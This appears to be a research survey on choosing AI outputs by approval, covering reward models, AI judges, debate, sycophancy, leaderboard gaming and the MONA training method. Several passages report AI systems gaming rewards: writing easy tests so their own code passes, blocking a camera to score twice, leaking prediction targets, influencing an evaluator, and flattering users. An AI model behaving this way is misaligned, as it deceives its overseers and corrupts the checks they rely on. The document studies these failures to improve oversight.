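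*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a test of whether developers could gain an advantage by submitting several versions of a model to Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes. Researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. On the usual Elo scale, a 38-point lead means people prefer the higher-scoring version about 55% of the time, so small differences in approval can move a model several places.

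LMArena, which runs the site, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that its policy, published in March 2024, let any company test private versions. It also points out that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, so chance could easily explain the gap. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, but LMArena objects that the size of those gains depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen.

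LMArena itself estimates that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each inflates the best score by about 11 points, and the advantage fades as new votes come in. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If every vote is close to a coin toss, a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points. The top score among 50 equally good versions would then be too high by about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, by chance.

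*Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note on the dispute, distinguishes this luck from real differences between versions. LMArena argues that if voters really do prefer one version, helping the company find it is the purpose of a ranking.

That is a fair defence of the ranking as a measure of popularity, but new votes correct only for luck. If most voters like confident answers, a confident version will keep its lead as more votes come in, even if it is less accurate. LMArena's planned remedy has the same limit. If a company has tested more than ten versions in parallel, the site will mark the published score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in. Neither side measured whether the winning versions were more accurate, so the dispute doesn't show whether selection by vote favoured convincing answers over correct ones.

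Singh and colleagues found signs that a model can improve at the Arena without improving in general. Increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70% raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, but had limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the result may not apply to human voters. The experiment also tested the effect of training rather than selection.

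### Selecting replies that change minds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how selection affects accuracy. They had models talk with British adults to change their opinions on political issues. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's view. At each turn of a new conversation, this evaluator picked the reply with the largest predicted shift from at least 12 candidates.

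With Llama models as proposers, selection moved people's opinions by an extra 2.32 points on a 100-point scale, and the share of factual claims that were accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points. An AI model with web search checked the claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

The loss of accuracy was small given how much selection the researchers applied. Picking the best of 12 replies adds at most 1.6 nats per turn. Over seven turns, the average conversation length, the total could reach 11 nats, more than from choosing once among 60,000 candidates. The true figure is lower if the candidate replies resembled one another. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that such similarity is why selection did less for commercial models, whose persuasiveness rose by only 0.63 points on average.

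False claims seem to have been a side effect of selection rather than the reason it made replies more persuasive. The selected replies contained more factual claims, and conversations with more claims persuaded people more. When the researchers told one Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Similarly, if the flood panel liked reports full of figures, the winning report could contain more wrong figures without anyone intending it.

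Training had a different effect from selection here. When the researchers trained the Llama models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 points and persuasiveness hardly changed. So results about training don't necessarily apply to selection, even with the same models and goal.

The experiment is an imperfect test of selection by approval because the evaluator predicted changes of opinion, and people can approve of a reply without changing their minds. In addition, the researchers' only comparison was between selection and no selection, so they couldn't tell whether accuracy would keep falling if the evaluator chose from longer lists of replies.

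### Hearing both sides

Selecting for persuasiveness can also help people find the truth if it strengthens the arguments on both sides of a question. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo with access to the story argued for different answers. In the comparison condition, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the person judging could see its replies to probing questions.

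Each debater or adviser wrote 16 drafts of every argument, and another AI model selected the one it predicted the judge would find most persuasive (best-of-16). A separate tool marked any quotation that matched the story word for word.

| Help available | Accuracy of human judges | Accuracy of AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how hard they selected the arguments, though only with AI judges. The judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers did. In debates, selection improved the case for the right answer more than the case for the wrong one, while with a single adviser it improved the case for the wrong answer more. The researchers suggest that the models already argued well for right answers, so selection had more room to improve the case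 for wrong ones.

People did well in debates between heavily selected (best-of-16) arguments. They saw only arguments selected this heavily, so the experiment doesn't show that harder selection made them more accurate.

Khan and colleagues' procedure also differs from best-of-n on plans because the evaluator selected arguments, and there were always just two answers to choose from. Drawing more drafts couldn't introduce a strange new answer that appealed to the judge. For the city, the equivalent would be to shortlist two flood plans, pick the strongest case for each from many drafts, and let the panel decide after reading both. This wouldn't correct a mistake in the shortlist.

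AI judges were also less accurate when debaters could argue but not use verified quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without checkable evidence, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right. A flood panel can check a quotation from a survey, but it can't check a prediction of how much silt will build up over the next thirty years.

After debates, people were more likely to be right when they were more confident. Discarding judgements made with less than 75% confidence kept 65% of the questions and raised accuracy on them to 94%. A cautious panel could use a confidence threshold like this as a stricter filter, but it may fail against a proposer trained to persuade. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, judges were completely confident in more of the wrong answers after the model was trained than before.

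Adding a second adviser may not help a judge as much as a debate does. In preliminary tests on programming problems, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gave AI judges two advisers who each defended their own answer without seeing the other's. The larger judge did no better than with one adviser, and the smaller judge did worse. This suggests much of the benefit of debate comes from having someone look for faults in the other side's case.

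Later experiments with people have also favoured debate, though by smaller margins. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate on disputed factual claims, and that debate beat a single adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. The researchers arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

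An accuracy of 57.6% isn't much better than guessing between two answers. Unlike Khan and colleagues' debaters, these debaters had no source text hidden from the judges, so they couldn't offer verified quotations from one. Carro and colleagues note that in earlier debates without this information gap, judges were often no more accurate than judges who answered directly. Combining several people's votes after the debate helped more, raising the group's accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. The experiment supports hearing both sides, but the debaters didn't use best-of-n, so it doesn't test whether people benefit when both sides choose each argument from more candidates.

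## Do reward models and AI judges share these weaknesses?

Reward models and AI judges also tend to favour confident and agreeable answers, partly because they learn from people who do. But selecting with a biased evaluator doesn't always strengthen the bias, and in some experiments the bias weakened. Recent AI judges are often good at picking out correct mathematics but much worse at finding a flaw in a long report, which is closer to what the flood panel has to do.

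### Where the biases come from

A reward model learns which of two answers people chose, but not why they chose it. If panel members prefer reports that confirm their own views, a reward model fitted to their choices will give higher scores to reports that agree with the reader.

A reward model can be biased even when its labellers are careful. If the better report is usually also the longer one, the model may learn to reward length itself.

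*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when a reward model picks up sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user who is wrong, from labellers' preferences. The result concerns pairs of answers in which one agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer are positive on average across these pairs, the reward model will give agreeing answers a higher average score. This assumes unlimited data and that people's choices follow the formula usually used to fit reward models.

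Strong preferences therefore count for more than mild ones. Suppose people choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. They choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons, yet the average log-odds of choosing it are about −0.09, so the reward model scores corrections slightly higher.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one that then led a public ranking. An older model could tell right from wrong answers to school mathematics problems no better than chance when the answers were similar in length. It did much better when the researchers padded the right answers to nearly three times the length. Several newer models had the opposite fault and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference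 for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

All five models scored wrong answers higher when the answers were stated flatly than when they expressed doubt. When the right answer expressed doubt, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. They also favoured answers that agreed with the user. On questions that a reward model otherwise got right, adding a user's wrong guess led it to favour that guess 24 to 63% of the time, depending on the model.

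Fein and colleagues reduced the length and doubt biases by removing a pattern corresponding to each from the reward model's internal activity. This didn't work for the agreement bias, because reducing the influence of wrong guesses also reduced the influence of right ones.

A measurable bias doesn't always harm selection much. When the reward models chose among 64 answers to each school mathematics problem, the length correction removed nearly all of the remaining link between score and length, but average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

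### When selection makes flattery worse

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of selection and sycophancy, using the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. The test covered 266 misconceptions and compared answers that agreed with the user's false belief with answers that corrected it. The reward model scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was deliberately tough, since each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 drafts as scored by another reward model.

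The researchers then told a language model to agree with users, sampled 4,096 answers to each misconception and used the Claude 2 reward model to pick one. Selection made the answers more truthful, but about 75% of the answers it picked for the hardest misconceptions still endorsed the false belief. An ideal evaluator, which picks a truthful answer whenever there is one, would have reduced that to about 25%. So a truthful answer was available for about three-quarters of the hardest misconceptions, and the reward model picked one in only about a third of those cases.

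Selection from ordinary drafts also reduced two kinds of sycophancy: adopting a wrong answer the user had suggested, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Reinforcement learning with the same reward model again had a different effect, making the second kind more common.

Shapira and colleagues' mathematics explains how selection can push either way. Their result for best-of-n can be written with density ratios, which measure how much likelier selection makes each draft. If a share p of the proposer's drafts are sycophantic, then

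change in that share = p(1 − p) × (average density ratio of sycophantic drafts − average density ratio of the others)

Selection therefore amplifies a bias only if biased drafts are over-represented among the highest scores. When there are many drafts to choose from, the average score of the biased ones matters much less than how many of them get the highest scores.

Suppose 10% of the flood plans contain the false claim that the panel's old river wall is sound. A fifth of these are so persuasive that they score higher than every plan without the claim, while the rest are clumsy and score lower than every plan without it.

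| Candidates | Chance that the winner wrongly praises the old wall |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 4.6% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 100 | 87% |

Choosing between two plans halves the problem, because clumsy plans almost always lose, but choosing among a hundred makes it nearly nine times worse. A city that tested its panel only on short lists would therefore wrongly conclude that the panel resisted flattery.

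Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. For each question containing a mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. As the number of best-of-n candidates increased, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that selection can reduce sycophancy overall while leaving a lot of it in the hardest cases.

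Shapira and colleagues also suspect that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who asked a question also rates the answers, as with ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings. They haven't tested this.

### Repeated revision with an AI judge

An AI judge's scores can become unreliable within a single conversation, without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 act as both judge and author. The judge scored a college application essay and suggested improvements, and the author rewrote it. They ran five rounds on each of 23 essays. They also paid people with a background in the humanities to rate every version by the same criteria, without seeing the other versions of that essay.

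The judge's scores rose well above people's ratings, which stalled and then fell in the last round. Both kinds of score kept rising only on the criterion of grammar and punctuation.

The size of the gap depended on what the two roles had seen:

- When author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, a clear gap appeared. It was larger when both saw three rounds than when both saw one.
- When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance.
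- With GPT-4 in both roles, the judge's scores were still too high, but people's ratings also rose in the later rounds.

Pan and colleagues suspect that the writer and the judge misread the criteria in the same way because the same model played both roles. That can't be the whole explanation, since a copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only the current essay gave scores close to people's ratings. A city that revises a plan several times might therefore get a more reliable final score from an evaluator who hasn't seen the earlier versions. Using a different model as judge might also help, but the experiment didn't test this, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that leading AI judges share more of their remaining errors than weaker judges do.

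### How well recent AI judges choose

In mathematics, the model that proposes solutions is now often weaker than the judge that chooses among them. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) describes a method in which an AI judge compares candidates two at a time. GPT-5.2 wrote the candidates for problems from HMMT, a student competition. It wrote no correct solution for 57% of the problems, and the judge passed over a correct one for only 1.1%. So when there was a correct candidate, the method chose one about 97% of the time, although some of those choices were easy because most candidates were correct. On another dataset, it chose a correct candidate only about 55% of the time when there was one.

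Judges can also recover a correct answer that most candidates missed. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that an AI judge solved a net seven more of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 than picking the most common answer would have.

Proofs are harder to check than final answers, but here too AI judges come close to human accuracy. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), GPT-5 judged 89.3% of 292 AI-written proofs correctly, while human graders managed 90.4% on a different set. However, small changes in strictness can greatly affect how many incorrect proofs are accepted. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that accepts a proof only if all 16 of its AI judgements are favourable. It accepted about 1% of incorrect proofs. Requiring only 14 raised that to 17%.

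Judges do much worse on long, open-ended work. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on research reports and records of how AI agents had produced them. Each original was paired with a copy containing one realistic flaw, and a judge succeeded if it gave the original a higher score. The best success rate was 47.5% on reports and 45.7% on flaws in the agents' reasoning. Ties counted as failures, so these rates don't mean that the judges did worse than guessing, but a tie gives no basis for choosing between the two versions.

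Accuracy fell further when the judges had to find the original among four to seven flawed versions, especially in the long records of the agents' work. Checking one step or passage at a time helped, raising GPT-5.4's success rate on flaws in reasoning from 37.1% to 55.7%. For the flood panel, this suggests marking the silt assumption, the cost table and the hydrology separately before giving a plan an overall mark.

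A judge may also lack the evidence it needs. *OSReward* (2026) tested how well AI judges could tell whether an agent had completed a computer task. In one test, 88% of the judges' errors were accepting a task the agent hadn't completed. On tasks of more than 16 steps, accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, because the judges saw only the last five screenshots and couldn't confirm the earlier steps.

### Does ordinary accuracy predict good selection?

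A judge's agreement with reference scores across many questions can be a poor guide to how well it picks the best answer to each one. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable. But choosing its top-rated answer gave only 21% of the improvement over a random pick that perfect selection would have given.

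Most of the agreement was about which questions had received good answers in general. Among answers to the same question, the correlation was only 0.27. This is like a panel that is much better at telling which cities received good sets of plans than at telling which plan a city should build. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs tied.

In a test with pairs of answers, GPT-5 achieved 61% of the possible improvement when it compared the two answers directly, up from 21% when it scored each alone. Some of the pairs were easy, and the advantage was less consistent with four answers. The reference scores weren't verified answers, so the experiment shows how well GPT-5 matched another measure of quality, not how often it was right.

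Accuracy is a better guide when it is measured by comparing candidates for the same task. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models' accuracy on its test was a strong signal of their best-of-n performance, but not enough to predict the results of training. *Whether or Where?* used part of its data to predict where limiting the number of candidates would help, and checked the predictions on the rest. Accuracy at ranking candidates predicted where a limit would help about as well as a special test of the top-scoring answers did.

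That result covers lists of up to 32. On a longer list, a rare fault can ruin selection while hardly affecting accuracy. For example, the barrier that would trap river water behind the city turned up once in 1,000 drafts and always got the highest score. A random pair of drafts includes it about 0.2% of the time, so an evaluator that ranked every other plan perfectly would be about 99.8% accurate on pairs. But it would probably choose that barrier from a list of a thousand.

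A reward model's high accuracy can also depend on how the test is formatted. *reWordBench* (2025) found that changing only the format of mathematical answers could cut a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. A proposer that writes in an unfamiliar style could also lower the model's accuracy.

Pairwise tests can also make a judge look worse than it is. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, point out that most of a judge's inconsistency comes from pairs of texts of nearly equal quality, where a wrong ranking does little harm. They recommend reporting results separately for pairs that are close in quality and pairs that are far apart. A city choosing an evaluator would care most about the pairs that are far apart, because ranking a dangerous barrier above a sound wall matters far more than swapping two good walls.

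## What changes when a plan can be judged only after it is carried out?

In the experiment closest to the city's problem, experts rated an AI model's research proposals above those of human researchers, but the advantage disappeared after other researchers carried out the projects.

Plans are harder to judge than most of the answers discussed so far. A mathematics problem has a correct answer, and a computer can run a software patch, but the flood panel has only the proposer's description of each plan and forecast of the damage it would prevent. Omissions are especially hard to notice. Testing a patch with an empty list will expose a failure on that input, even if the programmer never thought of it. But nothing on the page looks wrong when a flood plan omits who will maintain the pumps.

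Results also come too late to teach the panel much. If the city chooses a plan every five years and a severe storm comes every thirty, the panel makes about six choices for each result it sees. That result can also mislead. *IdeaScientist* (2026), which is about AI systems that propose research, notes that carrying out an idea is costly and that the result depends on both the quality of the idea and the skill of whoever does the work. If a well-designed barrier failed because its concrete was poured badly, the plan would look bad.

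### Research proposals before and after the work

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics in language-model research. Only about 200 per topic were distinct. The model ranked these by comparing them in pairs over five rounds, and the researchers took the top 4 to 11 on each topic, 49 in all. They also paid 49 experts to write one proposal each on the same topics. An AI model then put all the proposals into the same style, and 79 reviewers rated them from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them.

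The AI proposals averaged 5.64 for novelty, and the experts' proposals averaged 4.84. The AI proposals also scored slightly higher on expected effectiveness and slightly lower on feasibility, but those differences could be due to chance. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting they found a proposal (0.85) and very weakly with how feasible they thought it was (0.10). Choosing proposals by overall score would therefore do little to remove impractical ones.

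The AI ranking was probably not very accurate. The model could tell accepted conference papers from rejected ones 71.4% of the time when both were rewritten as proposals, but on the study's own proposals it matched the reviewers' verdicts only 53.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The reviewers agreed with each other only 56.1% of the time, compared with 71.9% for reviewers of finished conference papers, who can see the results.

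The follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), recruited 43 researchers to carry out proposals from the first study. Each picked some topics and received a random proposal on one of them, without learning whether an expert or the AI model had written it. The model had written 24 of the proposals and experts had written 19. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper on the results. Then 58 reviewers wrote 181 blind reviews.

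| Average rating (1–10) | AI, before | AI, after | Experts, before | Experts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI proposals lost between 1.0 and 2.0 points on each rating, while the experts' proposals lost 0.6 on the overall rating and hardly changed on the others. The difference between these drops was statistically significant for all four ratings. The AI proposals had scored higher than the experts' on every rating and now scored lower, but this final deficit could be due to chance when each project counts once. So there is good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI proposals relative to the experts', but only weak evidence that the AI proposals were worse.

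When reviewers saw only the proposals, they often assumed that a method would work. One called a proposal exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". Once they had results, reviewers noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that doesn't exist. Another won praise for a planned study with native speakers of several languages, but the researcher who carried out the proposal used an AI judge instead, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers dropped a planned human evaluation from six AI proposals in this way, but excluding those proposals from the analysis didn't change the conclusions.

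### How much of the drop was luck?

Part of the drop is probably regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. The 24 AI proposals in the follow-up had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness in the first study, compared with 5.48 for all 49. The 19 expert proposals had averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for their full set. By chance, the follow-up used above-average AI proposals and below-average expert ones. If those differences were entirely due to rating errors, they would explain about 0.8 points of the 1.8-point difference between the two drops in effectiveness, leaving about one point unexplained.

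The people who carried out the proposals might also have affected the results. Those with experts' proposals spent 113 hours on average, and those with AI proposals spent 94. But reviewers thought both groups had followed the original proposals about equally well and written equally good code. Reviewers used somewhat different criteria before and after the work was done, which affected both kinds of proposal.

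Within each group, ratings given before the work were almost unrelated to ratings given after it. For overall scores, the correlation was −0.09 among AI proposals and 0.16 among experts' proposals. With so few projects, both figures are compatible with a true correlation of 0.3. If the flood panel's marks had that correlation with quality, and both marks and quality followed a bell curve, the best-rated of a hundred plans would be about 0.75 standard deviations better than average, compared with 2.5 if the marks matched quality perfectly.

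All the proposals were about prompting language models, and the AI model dates from 2024, so the size of the drop may differ for other kinds of plan and for current models.

### Can current models forecast results?

Newer models can forecast the results of some experiments fairly well. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), three AI models proposed and tested 288 changes to machine-learning programs, using tasks from eight past competitions. Five models then forecast the score after each change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether the score would rise or fall.

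Its forecasts had an R² of 0.49 with the results, a correlation of 0.7. If forecasts and results both follow a bell curve, the idea with the highest forecast delivers on average about 70% of the best idea's gain, roughly what the fair panel achieved in the earlier example. Choosing by the forecasts of Kimi K3, the weakest forecaster, would deliver 36%. Accuracy also varied by task. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on one task and 0.39 on another.

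Bansal and colleagues found that every model underestimated large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically forecast about 1.2. But someone choosing between ideas sees the forecast first, and from that side the error runs the other way. The forecasts rose by 0.61 for each point of actual change, so a straight-line fit in the other direction has a slope of

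R² / 0.61 = 0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.8

The average result was therefore about 80% of what Opus 5.5 forecast and, by the same calculation, 62% of what Kimi K3 forecast. Ideas chosen for their high forecasts would still tend to fall short of those forecasts.

The city's task is harder than the forecasters' task. The forecasters could read the code for each change, and the three strongest did worse without it. The researchers also asked that half the changes make the score worse, which probably made good and bad ideas easier to tell apart than they would be in a list of plans that are all meant to help.

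Other studies compare AI judgements with expert opinion or with later publications, because nobody carried out the proposals. *Ideation Arena* (2026) tested 14 AI judges against the preferences of 105 researchers. The judges agreed with the researchers' overall choices 59.5 to 72.6% of the time, and did worst on feasibility. In blind reviews reported in *IdeaTaste* (2026), AI proposals scored 20 points below published papers on expected success but only 4 points below on presentation, so a panel that relied on presentation would miss most of the difference in expected success.

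In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) gave a Llama model access to research published before June 2023 and compared its ideas with papers from the next 30 months. An idea scored well if it resembled a paper that was widely cited or appeared at a leading conference. Among ideas from the version that searched the literature, those an AI judge rated more novel scored lower (correlation −0.29), while those it rated more feasible scored higher (0.25). But a truly original idea might resemble no published paper and score zero, so this is weak evidence that the judge overvalued novelty.

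### Acting in small steps

Drexler recommends small steps, which let evaluators revise the plan as results come in, so they don't have to foresee everything. Before committing to a barrier, the city could measure silt at the river mouth for two winters to test the assumption which no one on the panel could judge.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* that revising ideas after seeing their results can work much better than choosing from a longer list of ideas. They had AI models propose ways to train small language models, ran the experiments automatically, and showed the models the results before the next round of proposals. Within ten rounds, a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems rose from the baseline's 48.0% to 69.4%. On a second task, training time fell from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 minutes, though the best human solution took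 2.1 minutes.

The researchers also compared revision with best-of-n on the second task, using GPT-5 and up to 240 ideas. Both methods chose ideas by measured results, so overrated plans were not a problem for best-of-n. Revision still did clearly better once the proposer had seen its first results.

Those experiments took less than half an hour each, and the early results were good evidence about later ones. But a city can learn little from a half-built barrier about how the finished one will perform in a storm. If the city learns nothing useful between steps, it is still choosing each step by approval.

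Proposers can also game measured results. In early versions of the second task, they repeatedly made changes that let the language model see the words it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues had to redesign the test to prevent this.

### Approving each step by foresight

Google DeepMind researchers have proposed a training method that avoids rewarding a system for results its overseer didn't foresee. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", change what the system tries to maximize when it chooses a step:

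- Ordinary reinforcement learning: reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps
- MONA: reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step

Under MONA, the overseer approves a step according to how useful it seems for the future, without waiting to see what happens. Suppose a system managing a city's flood defences could reduce recorded flooding by moving the river gauges uphill. Ordinary training would reward the move when the readings fell. MONA would reward it only if the overseer had thought beforehand that moving the gauges was a good idea.

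Farquhar and colleagues tested this on three tasks, using the same feedback for ordinary training and MONA. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, and its programs did badly on a separate, thorough set of tests. With MONA, it passed fewer of its own tests but wrote better programs. In the second task, a model was supposed to decide on loans without considering the applicant's nationality. Its decisions depended on nationality after ordinary training but not after MONA.

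The third task was a simple grid game in which the system should push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, so a system that blocked the camera could score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports released results in which the system blocked the camera and scored twice 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA. With MONA, it did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

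The protection works only if approval doesn't depend on the plan's results. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model finished the job. The model learned to influence the copy's decision, and nationality again affected the loans.

A system trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. In its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, number 37, that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. They judged the method probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025. Their experiments don't measure this drawback well, because each task contained a way to cheat and none was designed to reward a brilliant move that the overseer would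 reject.

These results also don't show how good an overseer has to be. In the grid game, MONA could handle quite noisy approval if the system also looked several steps ahead, but random errors are easier to handle than a consistent preference for impressive plans. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one trained on examples. The best version never gamed the camera but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Most of Heath's results came from single runs, and training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the system may not have learned enough to discover how to cheat.

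MONA removes the reward for setting up a result that the overseer doesn't understand, but by Farquhar and colleagues' own analysis, the system still has an incentive to make a human rater believe that a step will turn out well. MONA therefore relies on the kind of judgement that failed in the research-proposal experiment, where experts read a plan and predicted how well it would work.

A stronger forecaster could help, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on results. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that traders might foresee a trick and bet on its success. If the market paid out on recorded flood levels, traders who expected the gauges to be moved uphill would bid up that plan, and the overseer would approve it without knowing why. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. That is possible for a survey or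 a pumping station, but much harder for a barrier that protects no one until it is complete.

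## Do several evaluators and a penalty for disagreement help?

Extra evaluators help to the extent that they make different mistakes. If the city averages five panels' marks, it removes much of the error peculiar to each panel but none of the error that all five share. A penalty for disagreement doesn't catch shared errors either, because panels that make the same mistake don't disagree about it.

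### Three ways to combine scores

An *evaluator ensemble* is a group of evaluators plus a rule that turns their scores into one. Three rules are common:

- the average score
- the lowest score
- the average score − λ × the variance of the scores

The amount subtracted in the last rule is a *disagreement penalty*. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets the weight given to disagreement.

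Suppose one of the flood panel's five members is a sediment specialist who recognises that the barrier plan is too optimistic about silt. The table uses λ = 0.1.

| Plan | Marks | Average | Lowest | Average with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier, with the specialist | 92, 91, 90, 91, 56 | 84 | 56 | 64.4 |
| Barrier, without the specialist | 92, 91, 90, 91, 91 | 91 | 90 | 91.0 |
| Higher river wall | 74, 76, 72, 75, 73 | 74 | 72 | 73.8 |

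With the specialist on the panel, the average still favours the barrier, while the other two rules favour the wall, which is the better plan. If an ordinary member replaces the specialist, all three rules favour the barrier.

The lowest-score rule has no λ to set, but it lets any one member veto a good plan by mistakenly giving it a low score. It also needs every member to score on the same scale. If one member's scores run twenty points below the others', that member alone will decide nearly every comparison. Reward models are prone to this problem because the usual way of fitting them determines only the differences between scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) addressed it in *Helping or Herding?* by training each reward model to keep the sum of the two scores in every pair close to zero.

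### How shared errors limit an ensemble

Take k equally accurate evaluators. Each one's error has a variance of 1, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair, so the k errors together have a variance of k + k(k − 1)ρ. Averaging divides the sum by k and its variance by k²:

variance of the average error = [k + k(k − 1)ρ] / k² = ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

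The second term shrinks as the city adds evaluators, but the first doesn't depend on k at all.

In the earlier example of a fair panel, quality also had a variance of 1, and the plan a perfect panel would choose from a hundred had an expected quality of 2.51. With an ensemble, the chosen plan's expected quality is 2.51 divided by the square root of (1 + the variance of the average error).

| Evaluators | Winner's quality if errors correlate at 0.5 | Winner's quality if errors are independent |
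|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 1.98 | 2.29 |
| 20 | 2.03 | 2.45 |
| No limit | 2.05 | 2.51 |

Five independent evaluators choosing among a hundred plans do as well as one evaluator choosing among a thousand. With a hundred plans, using five evaluators instead of one also cuts the gap between the winner's score and its quality from 1.77 to 0.46. If the evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the gap falls only to 1.19, and five evaluators already provide about three-quarters of the improvement that an unlimited number could.

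Dividing 1 by the variance of an ensemble's average error gives the number of independent evaluators it is equivalent to. This number can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the evaluators' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

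*Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a slightly better figure. Ten judges built on models that anyone can download were worth about 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. The judges still shared errors when they differed in model family, prompt style or training seed (the random numbers that start a training run).

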